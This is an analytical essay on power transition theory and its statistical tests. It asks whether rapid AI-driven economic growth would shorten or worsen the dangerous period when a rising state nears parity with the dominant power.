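# Power transition theory and AI-driven growth: would faster growth shorten or worsen the dangerous period near parity?

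## What power transition theory claims and how AI could bear on it

Power transition theory is a political science theory about when the strongest states go to war with each other. A. F. K. Organski set it out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it against historical data in *The War Ledger* (1980). Organski's central claim was that a major war becomes most likely when a rising state that is dissatisfied with its place in the world catches up in power with the strongest state. Much of the current interest in the theory comes from the rise of China.

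Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid. The most powerful state, called the dominant state, is at the top. It largely set the rules of trade and diplomacy and benefits from them. The other great powers are below it, followed by the middle powers, which matter mainly in their own regions. More than one pyramid can exist at a time, and Organski thought the Soviet Union led a rival order during the Cold War. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000), a later restatement of the theory, traces a state's power to its population, the productivity of that population and its political capacity, meaning how coherent and stable the state is.

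A challenger is a great power that has grown strong since the international order was set up and is dissatisfied with its place in it. Organski, quoted in Goldstein's *The War/Hegemony Debate 1*, a history of theories about cycles of war, wrote that such states usually arrive after others have divided the benefits. Challengers know they rival the leader in strength and expect to gain a great deal by taking its place.

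Power transition theory holds that major war requires both parity and dissatisfaction. Parity is rough equality of power, which researchers conventionally define as the challenger having between 80% and 120% of the dominant state's power. Dissatisfaction is a state's belief that the existing order gives it less than its power entitles it to. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* describes parity as the opportunity to fight and a low opinion of the status quo as the willingness to do so.

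The United States and Britain show why Organski needed both parity and dissatisfaction in his theory. American GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) passed Britain's between 1875 and 1880, and the two countries did not fight. Tammen and colleagues argue that this was because the United States was satisfied with the international order Britain led. The two countries had similar institutions, and British investors found a profitable market in America. The political scientist Jack Levy accepts that reading in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Steve Chan's book criticizing the theory.

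The explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested unless researchers can measure dissatisfaction without looking at whether war followed. Levy reports that they have tried, using measures such as the similarity of two states' alliances or the interest a state pays on its debt, but that every attempt has drawn substantial objections. He adds that a dissatisfied state may still choose a strategy with less risk of war. Organski's followers assume that the dominant state is satisfied because it built the order, but Chan argues that the United States has often tried to change the order it leads. Levy agrees with Chan that whether the dominant state is satisfied should be settled by evidence, not by definition.

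Scholars also disagree about which state starts the war, and when. Organski originally argued that the challenger does, shortly before it catches up. Levy objects that a challenger that attacks while it is still weaker will probably lose, and that it will be stronger if it waits. The dominant state has more reason to hurry, and might choose preventive war, which is war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Organski noticed the problem in 1958 and called an early attack by the rising state foolish, but he did not work the problem through. The 1980 study placed the outbreak after the challenger had passed the leader, while Tammen and colleagues reported in 2000 that newer research had moved it back to before the overtaking. They also doubted that a dominant state would choose preventive war, since breaking its own rules could split its alliance. Levy finds this unpersuasive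 because he sees no reason why allies who like the existing order would mind a broken norm more than a new dominant state.

Levy treats attack by the rising state and preventive attack by the declining state as two separate routes to war. The difference matters a good deal when growth speeds up, because a challenger that is gaining quickly has more to gain from waiting, while a dominant state that is losing ground quickly can safely wait for less time.

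### Why a large latecomer catches up

Organski originally used "transition" to mean a change within a country as it industrializes, not the moment when one state passes another. In *Power Transition*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, he divided that change into three stages, while granting that the process is continuous.

A country in the stage of potential power lives mostly by subsistence farming. Capital and technical skill are scarce, the government is inefficient, and ordinary people have little to do with it beyond paying taxes. The population may be huge, but nobody can organize it to much effect. Organski's example was India, which other governments already treated with some deference because of the power it might have later.

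The stage of transitional growth begins when a country industrializes. Output per person rises, and the population grows because modern conditions cut the death rate. The central government expands its bureaucracy and gains more control over the country, and nationalism is often strong. These changes make the country more powerful relative to both the pre-industrial states behind it and the industrial states ahead of it. Organski thought the Soviet Union was just coming to the end of this stage.

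In the stage of power maturity, a country keeps getting richer, but more slowly. Since power is relative, a country can lose it just by growing more slowly than others. Organski said that the Western countries had slowed on reaching maturity and that the Soviet Union and China presumably would too, but that only the future could prove it.

In power transition theory, a country's power depends heavily on its population. A country with four times as many people as the leader needs only a quarter of the leader's output per person to match its total output, so a large country that industrializes late can catch up while most of its citizens are still fairly poor. Organski wrote that how much disruption a rising state causes depends on its size and how fast it industrializes. He thought that if the whole world had industrialized at the same time and speed, the ranking of states might not have changed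 much. Instead, countries industrialized one after another, beginning with England, and each grew rapidly for a short time.

As early as 1958, this reasoning led Organski to expect China's rise, although Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that he was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. It also led him to limit the theory to the period from about 1750, when no country was industrial, until perhaps 2050, by which time he guessed every country would be.

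### The balance of power and the Thucydides Trap

Organski wanted to replace balance of power theory. Its adherents start from anarchy, the absence of a world government to enforce laws, and conclude that states must look after themselves. They argue that if one state is far stronger than the rest, nobody can stop it from imposing its will and war follows, so equality keeps the peace. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, contrasts this with Organski's view that world politics is a hierarchy. In his view, the leader's great superiority keeps the peace because no challenger could hope to win, and equality is dangerous.

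The two theories also differ on where changes in power come from. In balance-of-power theory, a threatened state offsets a rival's gain mainly by finding allies. Organski accepted that this may have been true in the age of dynasties, when many kingdoms had similar strength and kings changed sides freely. He argued that it stopped being true with industrialization, because a country could then multiply its power by building factories at home, and its rivals could not make up the difference by changing alliances. Modern states also could not easily change partners, since trade and military ties bound them to one order or another.

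As evidence, Organski pointed to the century of general peace under British leadership from 1815 to 1914, and to the world wars that came when Germany and its allies were nearly equal to the leading powers. These are few cases, and some scholars reject the premise behind them. In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) find that neither Europe nor the wider world has had a dominant state in Organski's sense for any extended period, and that power transitions are remarkably rare. If they are right, Britain never held that position, and the long peace needs another explanation.

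Part of the disagreement may come from one side looking at Europe and the other at the world. Levy cites strong evidence that over the last five centuries the great powers usually banded together against a state that threatened to dominate Europe, but rarely against one that led the world in trade, finance and naval strength. Organski and his followers measure power by the size of the economy and largely ignore armies on land, so their theory mostly describes global leadership and is compatible with some balancing within Europe.

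Newspaper readers are more likely to know a looser idea, the "Thucydides Trap", which the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularized in his 2017 book *Destined for War*. He took the name from the ancient historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Allison argues that when one major power rises and another declines, there is strong pressure towards conflict that only skilful statecraft can relieve. He supports this with a list of historical cases. He did not acknowledge Organski, and Tadeusz Kugler, another reviewer in the 2020 roundtable, accuses him of rebranding nearly seventy years of research.

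The two are not the same, though. The rising state's dissatisfaction is essential to Organski's theory, and researchers in his tradition set a threshold for parity and try to test it. Levy illustrates the difference with Britain and America. The absence of war between them is a problem for Allison but not for Organski, whose theory does not predict war with a satisfied rising state. Writers on AI tend to use the looser version. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might compete over advanced AI, applies the name to any case in which a state's rise alarms its rivals.

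### Equality, overtaking and speed

Discussions of rising powers often fail to distinguish between parity, overtaking, and the speed of change. The ratio of the challenger's power to the dominant state's helps to separate them.

Parity means that the ratio of the challenger's power to the dominant state's is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the parity window is the time the ratio spends in that range. Overtaking is the moment when the ratio passes 1. The growth gap is the yearly rate at which the ratio changes, which is roughly the difference between the two states' growth rates. With a growth gap of 3% a year, a challenger half as powerful as the dominant state needs a little over 23 years to reach equality.

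Parity, overtaking and a gap in growth rates can occur separately. Two states might stay at a ratio of 0.9 for decades, which would keep them at parity without any overtaking or growth gap. A challenger at 0.4 might be gaining very fast and still be far from parity. Organski drew on more than one of these conditions, since his claim that peace is safest under a great preponderance of power is about the level, while his remarks on sudden sprints are about speed. According to the publisher's description of *The War Ledger*, the difference in growth rates between the two leading states destabilizes the system and brings on world wars.

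While growth rates stay within their historical range, an analyst can leave open whether the danger comes from parity itself or from rapid change, because a fast-rising state and a state near parity are often the same country. The distinction would matter if growth became several times faster. If parity is the danger, a larger growth gap would reduce it, because the two states would spend fewer years near parity, but if rapid change is the danger, the larger gap would increase it.

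### What AI-driven growth could change

AI-driven growth means economic growth that comes from machines doing work, especially mental work, that people now do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how it could reinforce itself. AI systems help write better algorithms, design better chips and manufacture more of them. Each of these advances improves AI, which then does more of the work on the next improvements, and success attracts more investment. They think the early stages may already be visible in the work coding agents do for AI engineers.

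A later possibility is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to pass through procurement, factories and daily practice, so the economy would lag well behind research. That is a good reason to doubt the largest estimates, but it is less reassuring about power transitions, because one state overtakes another through the difference in their growth rates, and slow or uneven adoption could make that difference larger.

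AI could change which state grows faster. In Organski's theory, the leading state's growth slows while a later industrializer grows quickly, but he thought automation might give mature countries "a further burst of power" and prolong their lead. He also believed that automation would eventually destroy the nation-state. AI might also shrink the advantage of a large population. If machines can do the work, having four times as many workers matters less than it did, and access to chips, electricity and capital becomes more important. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Transition*, find in their economic model that the American and Chinese shares of world output late in this century depend heavily on how quickly AI advances automation. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that Organski's framework can be applied to AI because AI affects the demographic,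 economic and political capacities from which the theory derives power.

AI could also change how fast the power gap between states changes. The power shifts that Organski studied took decades because industrializing states had to build railways, factories and schools. Rendall and colleagues warn that rapid self-improvement in AI could give one state a decisive advantage in much less time. A challenger might then go from well below parity to well above it in a few years. Or the dominant state might pull away from a challenger that had almost caught up, in which case the challenger, rather than the dominant state, would have reason to fear delay.

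AI could also make GDP a less reliable measure of power. Organski and Kugler measured power by national income, which made sense when winning wars depended on industry. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argue in *National Power After AI* that great innovations change what power consists of. The Industrial Revolution made certain raw materials, and the capacity to use them, central to a nation's strength, and railways favoured countries that had the ingredients of steel. The analysts suggest that AI may favour authoritarian states that already collect data on their own populations. Two countries with the same GDP might then differ greatly in power.

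Their leaders might not know it, either. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude it was ahead, or each fear it was about to fall behind.

Faster growth might also affect a challenger's dissatisfaction. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that abundance would ease tensions between states. But a challenger that expects treatment in proportion to its power could grow much richer and remain just as dissatisfied.

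AI-driven growth could reduce the danger of war by helping a challenger and a dominant state get past parity sooner, or it could increase the danger by giving whichever side is losing ground a stronger reason to act at once.

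## The first test, on great-power pairs from 1860 to 1980

In 1958 Organski argued from a few historical examples. In *The War Ledger*, he and Kugler compared his theory with two older ones to see which best fitted the record of war and peace among the strongest states since 1860.

Each of the three theories predicts which distribution of power leads to war and who is likely to attack. Balance of power theory predicts war when power is unequal, with the stronger side attacking. Collective security, the idea behind the League of Nations, holds that all states should unite against any aggressor. It implies that unequal power keeps the peace, that equality leads to war, and that the attacker will be weaker than the coalition it faces. Power transition theory also expects war at equality and an attack by the weaker side, but it attributes them to growth inside countries. Comparing equal pairs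 of states with unequal ones could therefore count against balance of power theory, but it could not separate the other two. To separate them, Organski and Kugler also had to look at whether one state was outgrowing another.

### How the test worked

Organski's theory is about who leads the world, so the main test covered only the states he and Kugler called contenders: the strongest state and any other with at least 80% of its power. If no other state came that close, they took the three strongest. They left out the United States until the Second World War, although it already had the largest economy. *Beyond Peace and War*, Rauch's article on the different kinds of power transition, cites their observation that the United States chose to keep its distance from Europe long after it had formally reached the top. This is a reasonable view of American policy, but excluding the United States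 affects the result, because with it included, Germany's rise past Britain before 1914 was a contest for second place.

Organski and Kugler then divided the years into periods of roughly two decades and counted each pair of contenders (a "dyad") in each period as one case. For each case, they noted whether the two states were at parity, whether one overtook the other, and whether they fought a major war.

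They measured power by total output. Elsewhere in the book they found that output alone does not predict who wins a war, because governments differ in how well they mobilize resources. They did not use that finding in their test of how wars begin, so a rich country counted as fully powerful even if its government was weak.

The test counted a war as major only if it had a great power on each side, battle deaths were exceptionally heavy, and the loser gave up territory or population. After 1860, only the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars qualified. These four wars are a small part of great-power warfare. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) cites Levy's count of 119 wars involving a great power between 1495 and 1975, including 64 with a great power on each side.

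The biggest wars are also not always the most important. Houweling and Siccama criticize other scholars for concentrating on very large wars, and give the example of Prussia's seven-week war with Austria in 1866. That war, which Organski and Kugler's definition excludes, was relatively small, but it allowed Bismarck to unify the states of northern Germany and turned Austria towards the Balkans.

### Twenty cases

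Kugler and Organski printed the result again in a 1989 review of research on the theory:

| Relation between the two contenders | No major war | Major war | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One much stronger (preponderance) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Parity without overtaking | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Parity with overtaking | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Contenders fought major wars in five of the ten cases where one was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. If the 20 cases were independent and the five wars were distributed among them at random, all five would fall in the overtaking group about 1.6% of the time (252 of 15,504 possible arrangements).

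The cases are not independent, though, because one world war puts several pairs of contenders at war at once. Japan was not a contender when it fought Russia, so the five entries in the table come from at most three wars. The probability that three wars would all fall in the overtaking group by chance is about 10.5%, and for two wars it is about 24%. These figures are rough because the same few states also recur in the peaceful cases, but they make the result suggestive rather than strong evidence.

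The table contains even less evidence that parity is dangerous in itself. If we ignore overtaking, contenders fought in 5 of the 16 cases at parity and in none of the 4 under preponderance. If parity made no difference, that split would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. Four cases are also too few to show that preponderance is safe. Even if half of all such cases ended in war, four in a row would be peaceful one time in sixteen. None of the six cases at parity without an overtaking ended in war either.

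The limited evidence suggests that the danger comes from overtaking rather than from parity alone. All five wars in the 16 cases at parity occurred among the ten overtakings. If wars were spread at random across the 16 cases, the chance of this would be just under 6%, before any correction for the overlap between cases. If overtaking itself is the source of danger, shortening the period near parity through faster growth might not make a transition any safer.

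Whether a faster overtaking is safer depends on whether the risk of war builds up each year or is fixed for each overtaking. War in half the cases over twenty years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.4% a year. If a pair faced that yearly risk for only five years, the total would fall to about 16%. If each overtaking instead carried a fixed 50% risk however long it took, speed would not affect the risk. Twenty-year cases cannot show which is closer to the truth, because they count sudden and gradual overtakings the same way.

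The table also sorts the cases by power alone, so it cannot show whether the rising states in the five peaceful overtakings were satisfied.

Other scholars doubted the procedure but found some support for the hypothesis. In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), Houweling and Siccama raised what they called very serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure and repeated the analysis with different data on power. In any such test, a researcher who chooses the periods with the dates of wars in mind may place an overtaking and a war in the same period when other boundaries would have separated them. To avoid this bias, the test in their 1992 article uses fixed periods of roughly twenty years, starting in 1816. It also counts every war with a major power on each side, not just the largest wars.

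The 1988 study supported the power transition hypothesis at the 5% significance level, both for the three or four strongest states and for all the major powers. Organski and Kugler had found a significant link only among the contenders. The replication makes it less likely that their result came just from their choice of data or periods. But it could not add many independent great-power wars to the sample, which is partly why later researchers turned to much larger samples.

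### Before or after the overtaking?

In Organski and Kugler's data, the wars came after the challenger had overtaken its rival. They had not expected this. When they set out the theory at the start of *The War Ledger*, they still named the weaker side as the likely aggressor, as Organski had in 1958.

William Thompson repeated the comparison in 1983 with a different index of power, based on navies, and found that the wars came before the overtaking, not after it. The First World War shows how both results could be right. It began shortly after Germany passed Britain in total output, but while the German navy was still well behind.

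The disagreement matters because the two dates suggest different motives. If war comes before the overtaking, the dominant state may be fighting to prevent it, or the challenger may be too impatient to wait. If war comes afterwards, it is harder to explain as a preventive war by the dominant state, which has already missed its best chance. A change in growth rates could also widen the gap between the two dates. If a challenger's economy suddenly grew much faster while warships took as long to build as before, it might lead in output for years before it led at sea, and each government could find a measure by which it was ahead.

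Organski's followers have not agreed on when war should be expected relative to parity. In Rauch's summary, the theory does not predict that rising powers will attack before parity, because they are not suicidal. That is sensible, but it is nearly the opposite of what Organski first argued. A theory is harder to test if its supporters can move the expected date of war when new data come in. *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (DiCicco and Levy, 1999) assessed the theory's changes using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how research programmes develop. It counted some as progress, including Douglas Lemke's "multiple hierarchy" model, which applies the theory to regional orders as well as to the whole world. Lemke's model allows the theory to be tested on new cases, whereas changing the expected date of war mostly helps it fit old ones.

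### Why challengers lost

If Germany had already passed Britain when it went to war, its defeat both times needs explaining. Organski and Kugler argued that the dominant state has allies, because other powerful states benefit from the existing order and help defend it. A challenger can therefore pass the leader and still be much weaker than the coalition it has to fight.

If a challenger has just drawn level with a dominant state whose allies add another 80% to its strength, the challenger has only about 56% of the coalition's power. With a growth gap of 3% a year over the whole coalition, it would need about 20 more years to catch up, and with a gap of 10%, a little over six. Loyal allies therefore delay when a challenger could expect to win, but rapid growth shortens the delay.

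Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, find the same pattern over a much longer period. They identify five global wars, which they define as wars over who leads the world economy and shapes its rules: fighting in Italy and the Indian Ocean from 1494 to 1516, the Dutch struggle with Spain from 1580 to 1608, the coalition wars against Louis XIV's France from 1688 to 1713, those against revolutionary France and Napoleon from 1792 to 1815, and the two world wars, which they count as one. The principal challenger never won. But the leader could still lose its position during the war to an ally that had started as its junior partner, as the Netherlands did to Britain and Britain did to the United States.

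Rasler and Thompson think that a declining leader has some choice about which rivals to resist and which to ally with, since it cannot fight every state that is gaining on it. They suggest that it favours states with a similar government, culture or ideology, and that the other state's location, orientation towards sea trade and capacity to innovate also matter.

Five cases over five centuries are a weak basis for a rule. The selection is also partly circular, because Rasler and Thompson count a conflict as a global war only if it produced a new concentration of power and leadership. Houweling and Siccama made this objection to earlier work by Thompson and George Modelski, arguing that if scholars define global wars by that outcome, no evidence could refute the claim that such wars concentrate power. The challengers' defeats are better evidence because the definition doesn't require them,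 since a victorious challenger could also have become a new leader.

This is in some tension with Organski's view that industrial growth changes power more than a switch of allies can. Organski can be right about that even if existing alliances decide who wins. But if they do, a careful challenger should compare itself with the whole opposing coalition, and passing the leader alone gives it little reason to attack. Misjudgement could be one reason challengers attacked anyway. *The Past and Future of War* argues that states rarely start system-wide wars by choice, and that these wars arise from mistakes about other states' resolve or military strength.

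### Lebow and Valentino's critique

Lebow and Valentino reject the view of history behind the test. They doubt that any state has held the dominant position for long, and they find that power transitions have mostly been peaceful and seldom result from different rates of economic growth. They conclude that wars cause transitions more often than transitions cause wars. They also find that rising and dominant powers have seldom fought each other, and that when they did, their main purpose was not to defend or revise the international order. War usually failed to resolve the conflicts of interest that a transition had created.

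Lebow and Valentino call transitions remarkably rare, yet Organski and Kugler found ten overtakings in about a century, partly because they counted any contender that passed another. When there are three contenders, one of the three pairs does not include the leader. Their table therefore partly tests a broader claim, that it is dangerous when any top state overtakes another. If a transition means a change at the very top, there are far fewer cases and even less data for statistical analysis.

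The finding that most transitions were peaceful weakens the theory less than it seems to. Answering a similar objection, Rauch argues that the theory never predicted war in every transition. He adds that some rising states have the necessary power but lack the "will to power", the readiness to use it to shape the international order. In his view, the United States missed or avoided a transition in the nineteenth century, rather than completing a peaceful one, and took up leadership only later. In *The Continuation of History*, Lemke (1997) also used the theory to explain peace, arguing that events at the end of the Cold War had significantly reduced the prospects for major war.

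These replies describe the theory's claims fairly, but its supporters can then explain away a peaceful overtaking by citing either satisfaction or a lack of will.

Lebow and Valentino's claim that wars cause transitions is a more serious challenge, since it reverses the theory's main causal link. Organski and Kugler found evidence against it in what they called the "phoenix factor". Defeated countries made up their losses in less than two decades, after which all the countries involved were about where they would have been without the war. If this holds, war interrupts growth but does not permanently change how countries rank by output. War may still change which country leads. In Rasler and Thompson's account, wars moved leadership from the Netherlands to Britain and from Britain to the United States, although they also think uneven economic growth led to those wars. Causation could therefore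 run both ways, with growth making war more likely and war determining which country leads next.

If Lebow and Valentino are right that growth has seldom produced power transitions, a transition caused by AI-driven growth would have few precedents. The historical cases would then be a poor guide to its danger, which could be greater or smaller than they suggest.

The disagreement about motives is partly about terminology. *The Past and Future of War* holds that the most aggressive states are rising powers seeking recognition as great powers and dominant powers seeking hegemony. The rising powers are similar to Organski's challengers, but the dominant powers fit his theory badly. If the strongest state may still start wars to gain more, as the book says Spain did under Philip II, a wide lead over rivals does not guarantee peace.

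## Statistical studies of parity, speed and war

Organski and Kugler examined only four major wars, so later researchers looked for more cases. Some counted smaller wars among the great powers or went back to earlier centuries. Others included almost every state in the world, which gave them hundreds of thousands of observations, but few of these resemble a contest for world leadership.

### More wars among the great powers

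The 1988 replication by Houweling and Siccama covered the years from 1816 to 1975 and used an index of relative power built by Doran and Parsons. They treated two states as unequal if their scores differed by 20% or more in any year of a period. Their counts, which Houweling and Siccama printed again in 1992, were:

| Relation between the two states | All major powers: pairs that fought | Three or four strongest: pairs that fought |
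|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, without overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| One overtakes the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Pairs that were equal without an overtaking fought about as often as unequal pairs. Pairs with an overtaking fought about twice as often, or three times as often among the strongest states. Defining equality more strictly does not strengthen the evidence that parity is dangerous. Of the ten pairs that stayed within 10% of each other without an overtaking, one fought, and neither of the two pairs within 5% did. Like the 1980 table, these counts suggest that the danger among great powers comes from overtaking, although 18 equal pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of parity.

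As in the 1980 table, the 33 pairs that fought come from far fewer wars. In 1914, for example, Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Britain, France and Russia, which makes at least six pairs from one war. Houweling and Siccama also counted a state as overtaking any weaker major power when it first joined the list of major powers, as the United States did in 1900 and China in 1950. They record China, the United States and Britain as having gone through a transition and fought between 1946 and 1965. That probably reflects China's late entry on the list, in the year the Korean War began, more than years of faster Chinese growth.

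Houweling and Siccama also doubt that one state overtaking another can explain why other states join their war. They suggest that a war spreads when power is so dispersed that nobody can stop it. In 1875, Britain and Russia warned Bismarck against further expansion at France's expense, and there was no war. In 1914, Britain waited, and its share of great-power strength was then lower, according to their data, than at any time since 1816.

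Woosang Kim extended the test to earlier wars in a 1992 study of the years from 1648 to 1815. Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a master's thesis at MIT, cites it as evidence that power transitions led to great-power wars long before industrialization. If so, Organski was right that power transitions are dangerous but wrong to limit his theory to the industrial age. Fogg also cites two other studies in which Kim compared alliances instead of single states and found similar patterns. Comparing alliances is hard in a large sample, because a state with dozens of allies cannot count on all of them equally.

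### Parity among all states

Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, tested the theory on regional hierarchies, such as South America's, as well as on the global one. They found strong support for it among major powers and some minor ones.

To decide which states belonged to the same region, they estimated how far each could project its power. In Fogg's description, a state's power declined with distance, adjusted for how many miles a day people could travel over the terrain at the time. Lemke estimated travel speeds from sources such as missionaries' records. The method still needs a cut-off, and it can put states that fight each other in different regions. Lemke separated India and China because of the Himalayas, but they went to war in 1962.

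Fogg replaced the cut-off with a sliding scale he called relevance, which combines how close two states are with the power of the stronger one. France and Germany score high, and Oman and Venezuela very low. His data include one observation per year for nearly every pair of states from 1821 to 2001, more than 571,000 in total.

Fogg measured power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. He preferred it to national output because a rich country with a small army may not worry its neighbours much. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997) had repeated Houweling and Siccama's test with both CINC and GDP, and Fogg reads their results as supporting the theory with either measure.

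Newer measures try to correct the weaknesses of both. *The Balance of Power and War* describes "surplus domestic product" (Anders, Fariss and Markowitz 2020), which subtracts the cost of keeping the population alive from GDP, so a poor country with a huge population counts for less. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) instead trained a model on past conflicts to estimate which state would win. These measures correlate strongly across all states, but they may disagree about when one country caught up with another, which is the date that matters most in a power transition study. None of CINC's six components measures computer chips or software, so the score of a state that gained power through AI might change little until the state used more energy or bought more weapons.

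In Fogg's data, war began in 0.11% of all observations. The rate was 3.2% among pairs in the top 10% for both relevance and parity, and 4.4%, or about 40 times the average, among those in the top 5% for both. Much of that increase probably comes from proximity and the involvement of strong states, because the most relevant 1% of observations had a rate of about 5% regardless of the balance of power. When Fogg controlled for relevance, pairs closer in power still fought more often, but the effect was much smaller.

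*The Balance of Power and War* reports a recent test covering 1816 to 2014, which found that the stronger state is more likely to start a confrontation, but that unequal pairs of states have fewer confrontations. The chapter presents these results as contradictory, the first supporting balance of power theory and the second supporting power transition theory. But both could be true, because they measure different things. Equal states may clash more often, while the stronger side starts most of the clashes between unequal ones. That would support Organski's claim that parity is dangerous but not his claim that the weaker side attacks.

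Neither effect is large. By the chapter's estimate, a state ten times as strong as another has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state of equal strength. Being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23. The balance of power therefore explains little about which of the world's thousands of pairs of states will fight, although even a small increase in the risk of war between the two strongest would matter.

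### Why equal states might fight more

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, offers an explanation based on uncertainty. In his model, a challenger makes a demand, and the defender accepts it or fights. War can happen because the challenger may not know the least favourable terms the defender would accept, and so may ask for too much. If it knew, it could ask for exactly those terms and there would be no war. Reed argues that this uncertainty is greatest near parity, and his statistical results are consistent with this.

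An example shows why that is plausible. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined power. If the two are equal but the challenger overrates its own strength by 20%, it will put its chances at about 55% instead of 50%. If it has only a tenth of the defender's power, the same mistake raises its estimate from about 9% to 11%, so the error matters less when the likely winner is obvious.

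Reed's argument gives some reason to want a short period near parity, since each year of uncertainty is another chance to misjudge. But rapid change could also worsen the uncertainty, because governments would be negotiating with out-of-date estimates.

*State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, challenges the idea that parity causes conflict and attributes the apparent effect to how states developed. For instance, neighbours that form at about the same time and under similar conditions might have both similar power and disputed borders. They would then fight more often than other pairs of states even if parity had no effect. The objection is strongest against studies dominated by small neighbouring states. It applies less to the United States and China, which share no border and reached similar strength by very different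 routes.

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow reports that his data on wars since 1648 do not support the theory, and that rising and dominant powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. But a list of wars leaves out pairs of states that stayed at peace, so it can show what states fought about but not whether parity made war more likely.

### Measuring dissatisfaction

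Some researchers measure a rising state's dissatisfaction by comparing its alliances with those of the dominant state. They assume that a rising state with many of the same allies accepts the existing order. But states often form alliances against a shared enemy. The Soviet Union fought Hitler alongside Britain and the United States but did not accept their order. The method is also of little use for the best-known peaceful transition, because the United States had almost no formal alliances when it overtook Britain.

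Lemke and Werner instead treated an unusual military buildup by a challenger as a sign of its commitment to changing the existing order, and one by the dominant state as a sign of its commitment to defending it. They found that war was more likely when the two states were at parity and the challenger's buildup was the greater. A buildup is a useful measure because it is visible before a war starts, but it can have other causes. A satisfied state might arm because it expects to be attacked, and it would then look dissatisfied in the data.

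Combining this measure with CINC creates another problem. Soldiers and military spending are two of CINC's six parts, so an arms buildup raises a state's measured power as well as its measured dissatisfaction. A study might then seem to show that parity and dissatisfaction together lead to war when it has found only that states arm before they fight.

Arms races may also affect strong and weak states differently. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, pointed out that nearly all research on whether mutual buildups turn disputes into wars had studied major states, and that nobody had systematically shown that minor states behave the same way.

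The Correlates of War project, which produces CINC and much of the other data on war, has judged which states wanted to change the status quo. Fogg hoped to use these judgements to measure dissatisfaction, but the project had made them only for pairs of states that came into conflict, so they could not help him predict which pairs would. He left dissatisfaction out of his regressions and wrote that his model "suffers greatly" without it.

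Fogg did use these judgements to study who started the wars. The state that wanted change started 49% of the wars in his broader group, which covered relevant states near parity, and 53% in the stricter group. He took this as evidence that defenders of the status quo often fight preventive wars, but that goes too far, because a state can defend the status quo without being in decline, and a declining state may want to overturn it. In some of his cases, neither side wanted change. The figures do count against the assumption that dissatisfied challengers start nearly all such wars. They also fit DiCicco and Levy's view that the research programme's treatment of timing, initiation and causes was a sign of degeneration.

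### Does faster change make war more likely?

Fogg found little earlier research on speed. He cited a 1997 doctoral dissertation by Carole Alsharabati, who concluded that slow transitions are more dangerous because the two states spend longer at parity, so there is more time for an incident to start a war. Fogg expected the opposite, because a state that is declining quickly has less time to negotiate or build up its defences. He accepted that both effects could exist and set out to find which was stronger.

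He measured speed as the average yearly change, over five years, in the difference between two states' CINC scores. He scaled each variable from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.064 means that moving from the slowest change in the data to the fastest raises the probability of war in a given year by 6.4 percentage points.

| Measure of change and other variables included | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Size of the change, nothing else included | 0.122 |
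| Size of the change, with relevance and difference in power | 0.089 |
| Size of the change, comparing each pair with itself over time, with further controls | 0.064 |
| Direction of the change in proportion to the pair's power, nothing else included | −0.002 (not significant) |
| Direction of the change in proportion to the pair's power, comparing each pair with itself over time, with further controls | −0.0035 (significant only at the 10% level) |

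The third row is Fogg's best evidence because it controls for any fixed difference between pairs, such as geography. Most of the data lie near the slow end of the scale, so a typical difference in speed (one standard deviation) adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, but that would roughly triple the average risk of 0.11%. Without controls, the risk rises mainly among the fastest fifth of cases, whether the gap is closing or widening. If that is right, a leader pulling rapidly away from its rival might also be dangerous.

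The result depends heavily on how Fogg measured change. CINC scores are shares of a world total, so in the first three rows the same proportional growth produces a bigger shift for a large state than for a small one. If two great powers each have 20% of world power and one rises to 21%, the gap between them changes by one percentage point. If two small states each have 0.1% and one doubles its share, the gap changes by only a tenth of a point, so the shift is measured as much slower. Fogg controlled for the pair's average power, but the speed measure may still partly capture the tendency of large states to fight more.

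The last two rows use proportional change, which is closer to the growth gap in power transition theory. They show no increase in danger and, if anything, a slight decrease. They are not a fair test of speed either, because they distinguish a widening gap from a closing one. If both are dangerous when they happen quickly, the two effects could cancel out. Fogg defined a proportional measure that ignored direction, which would have been a better test, but his regression tables do not include it.

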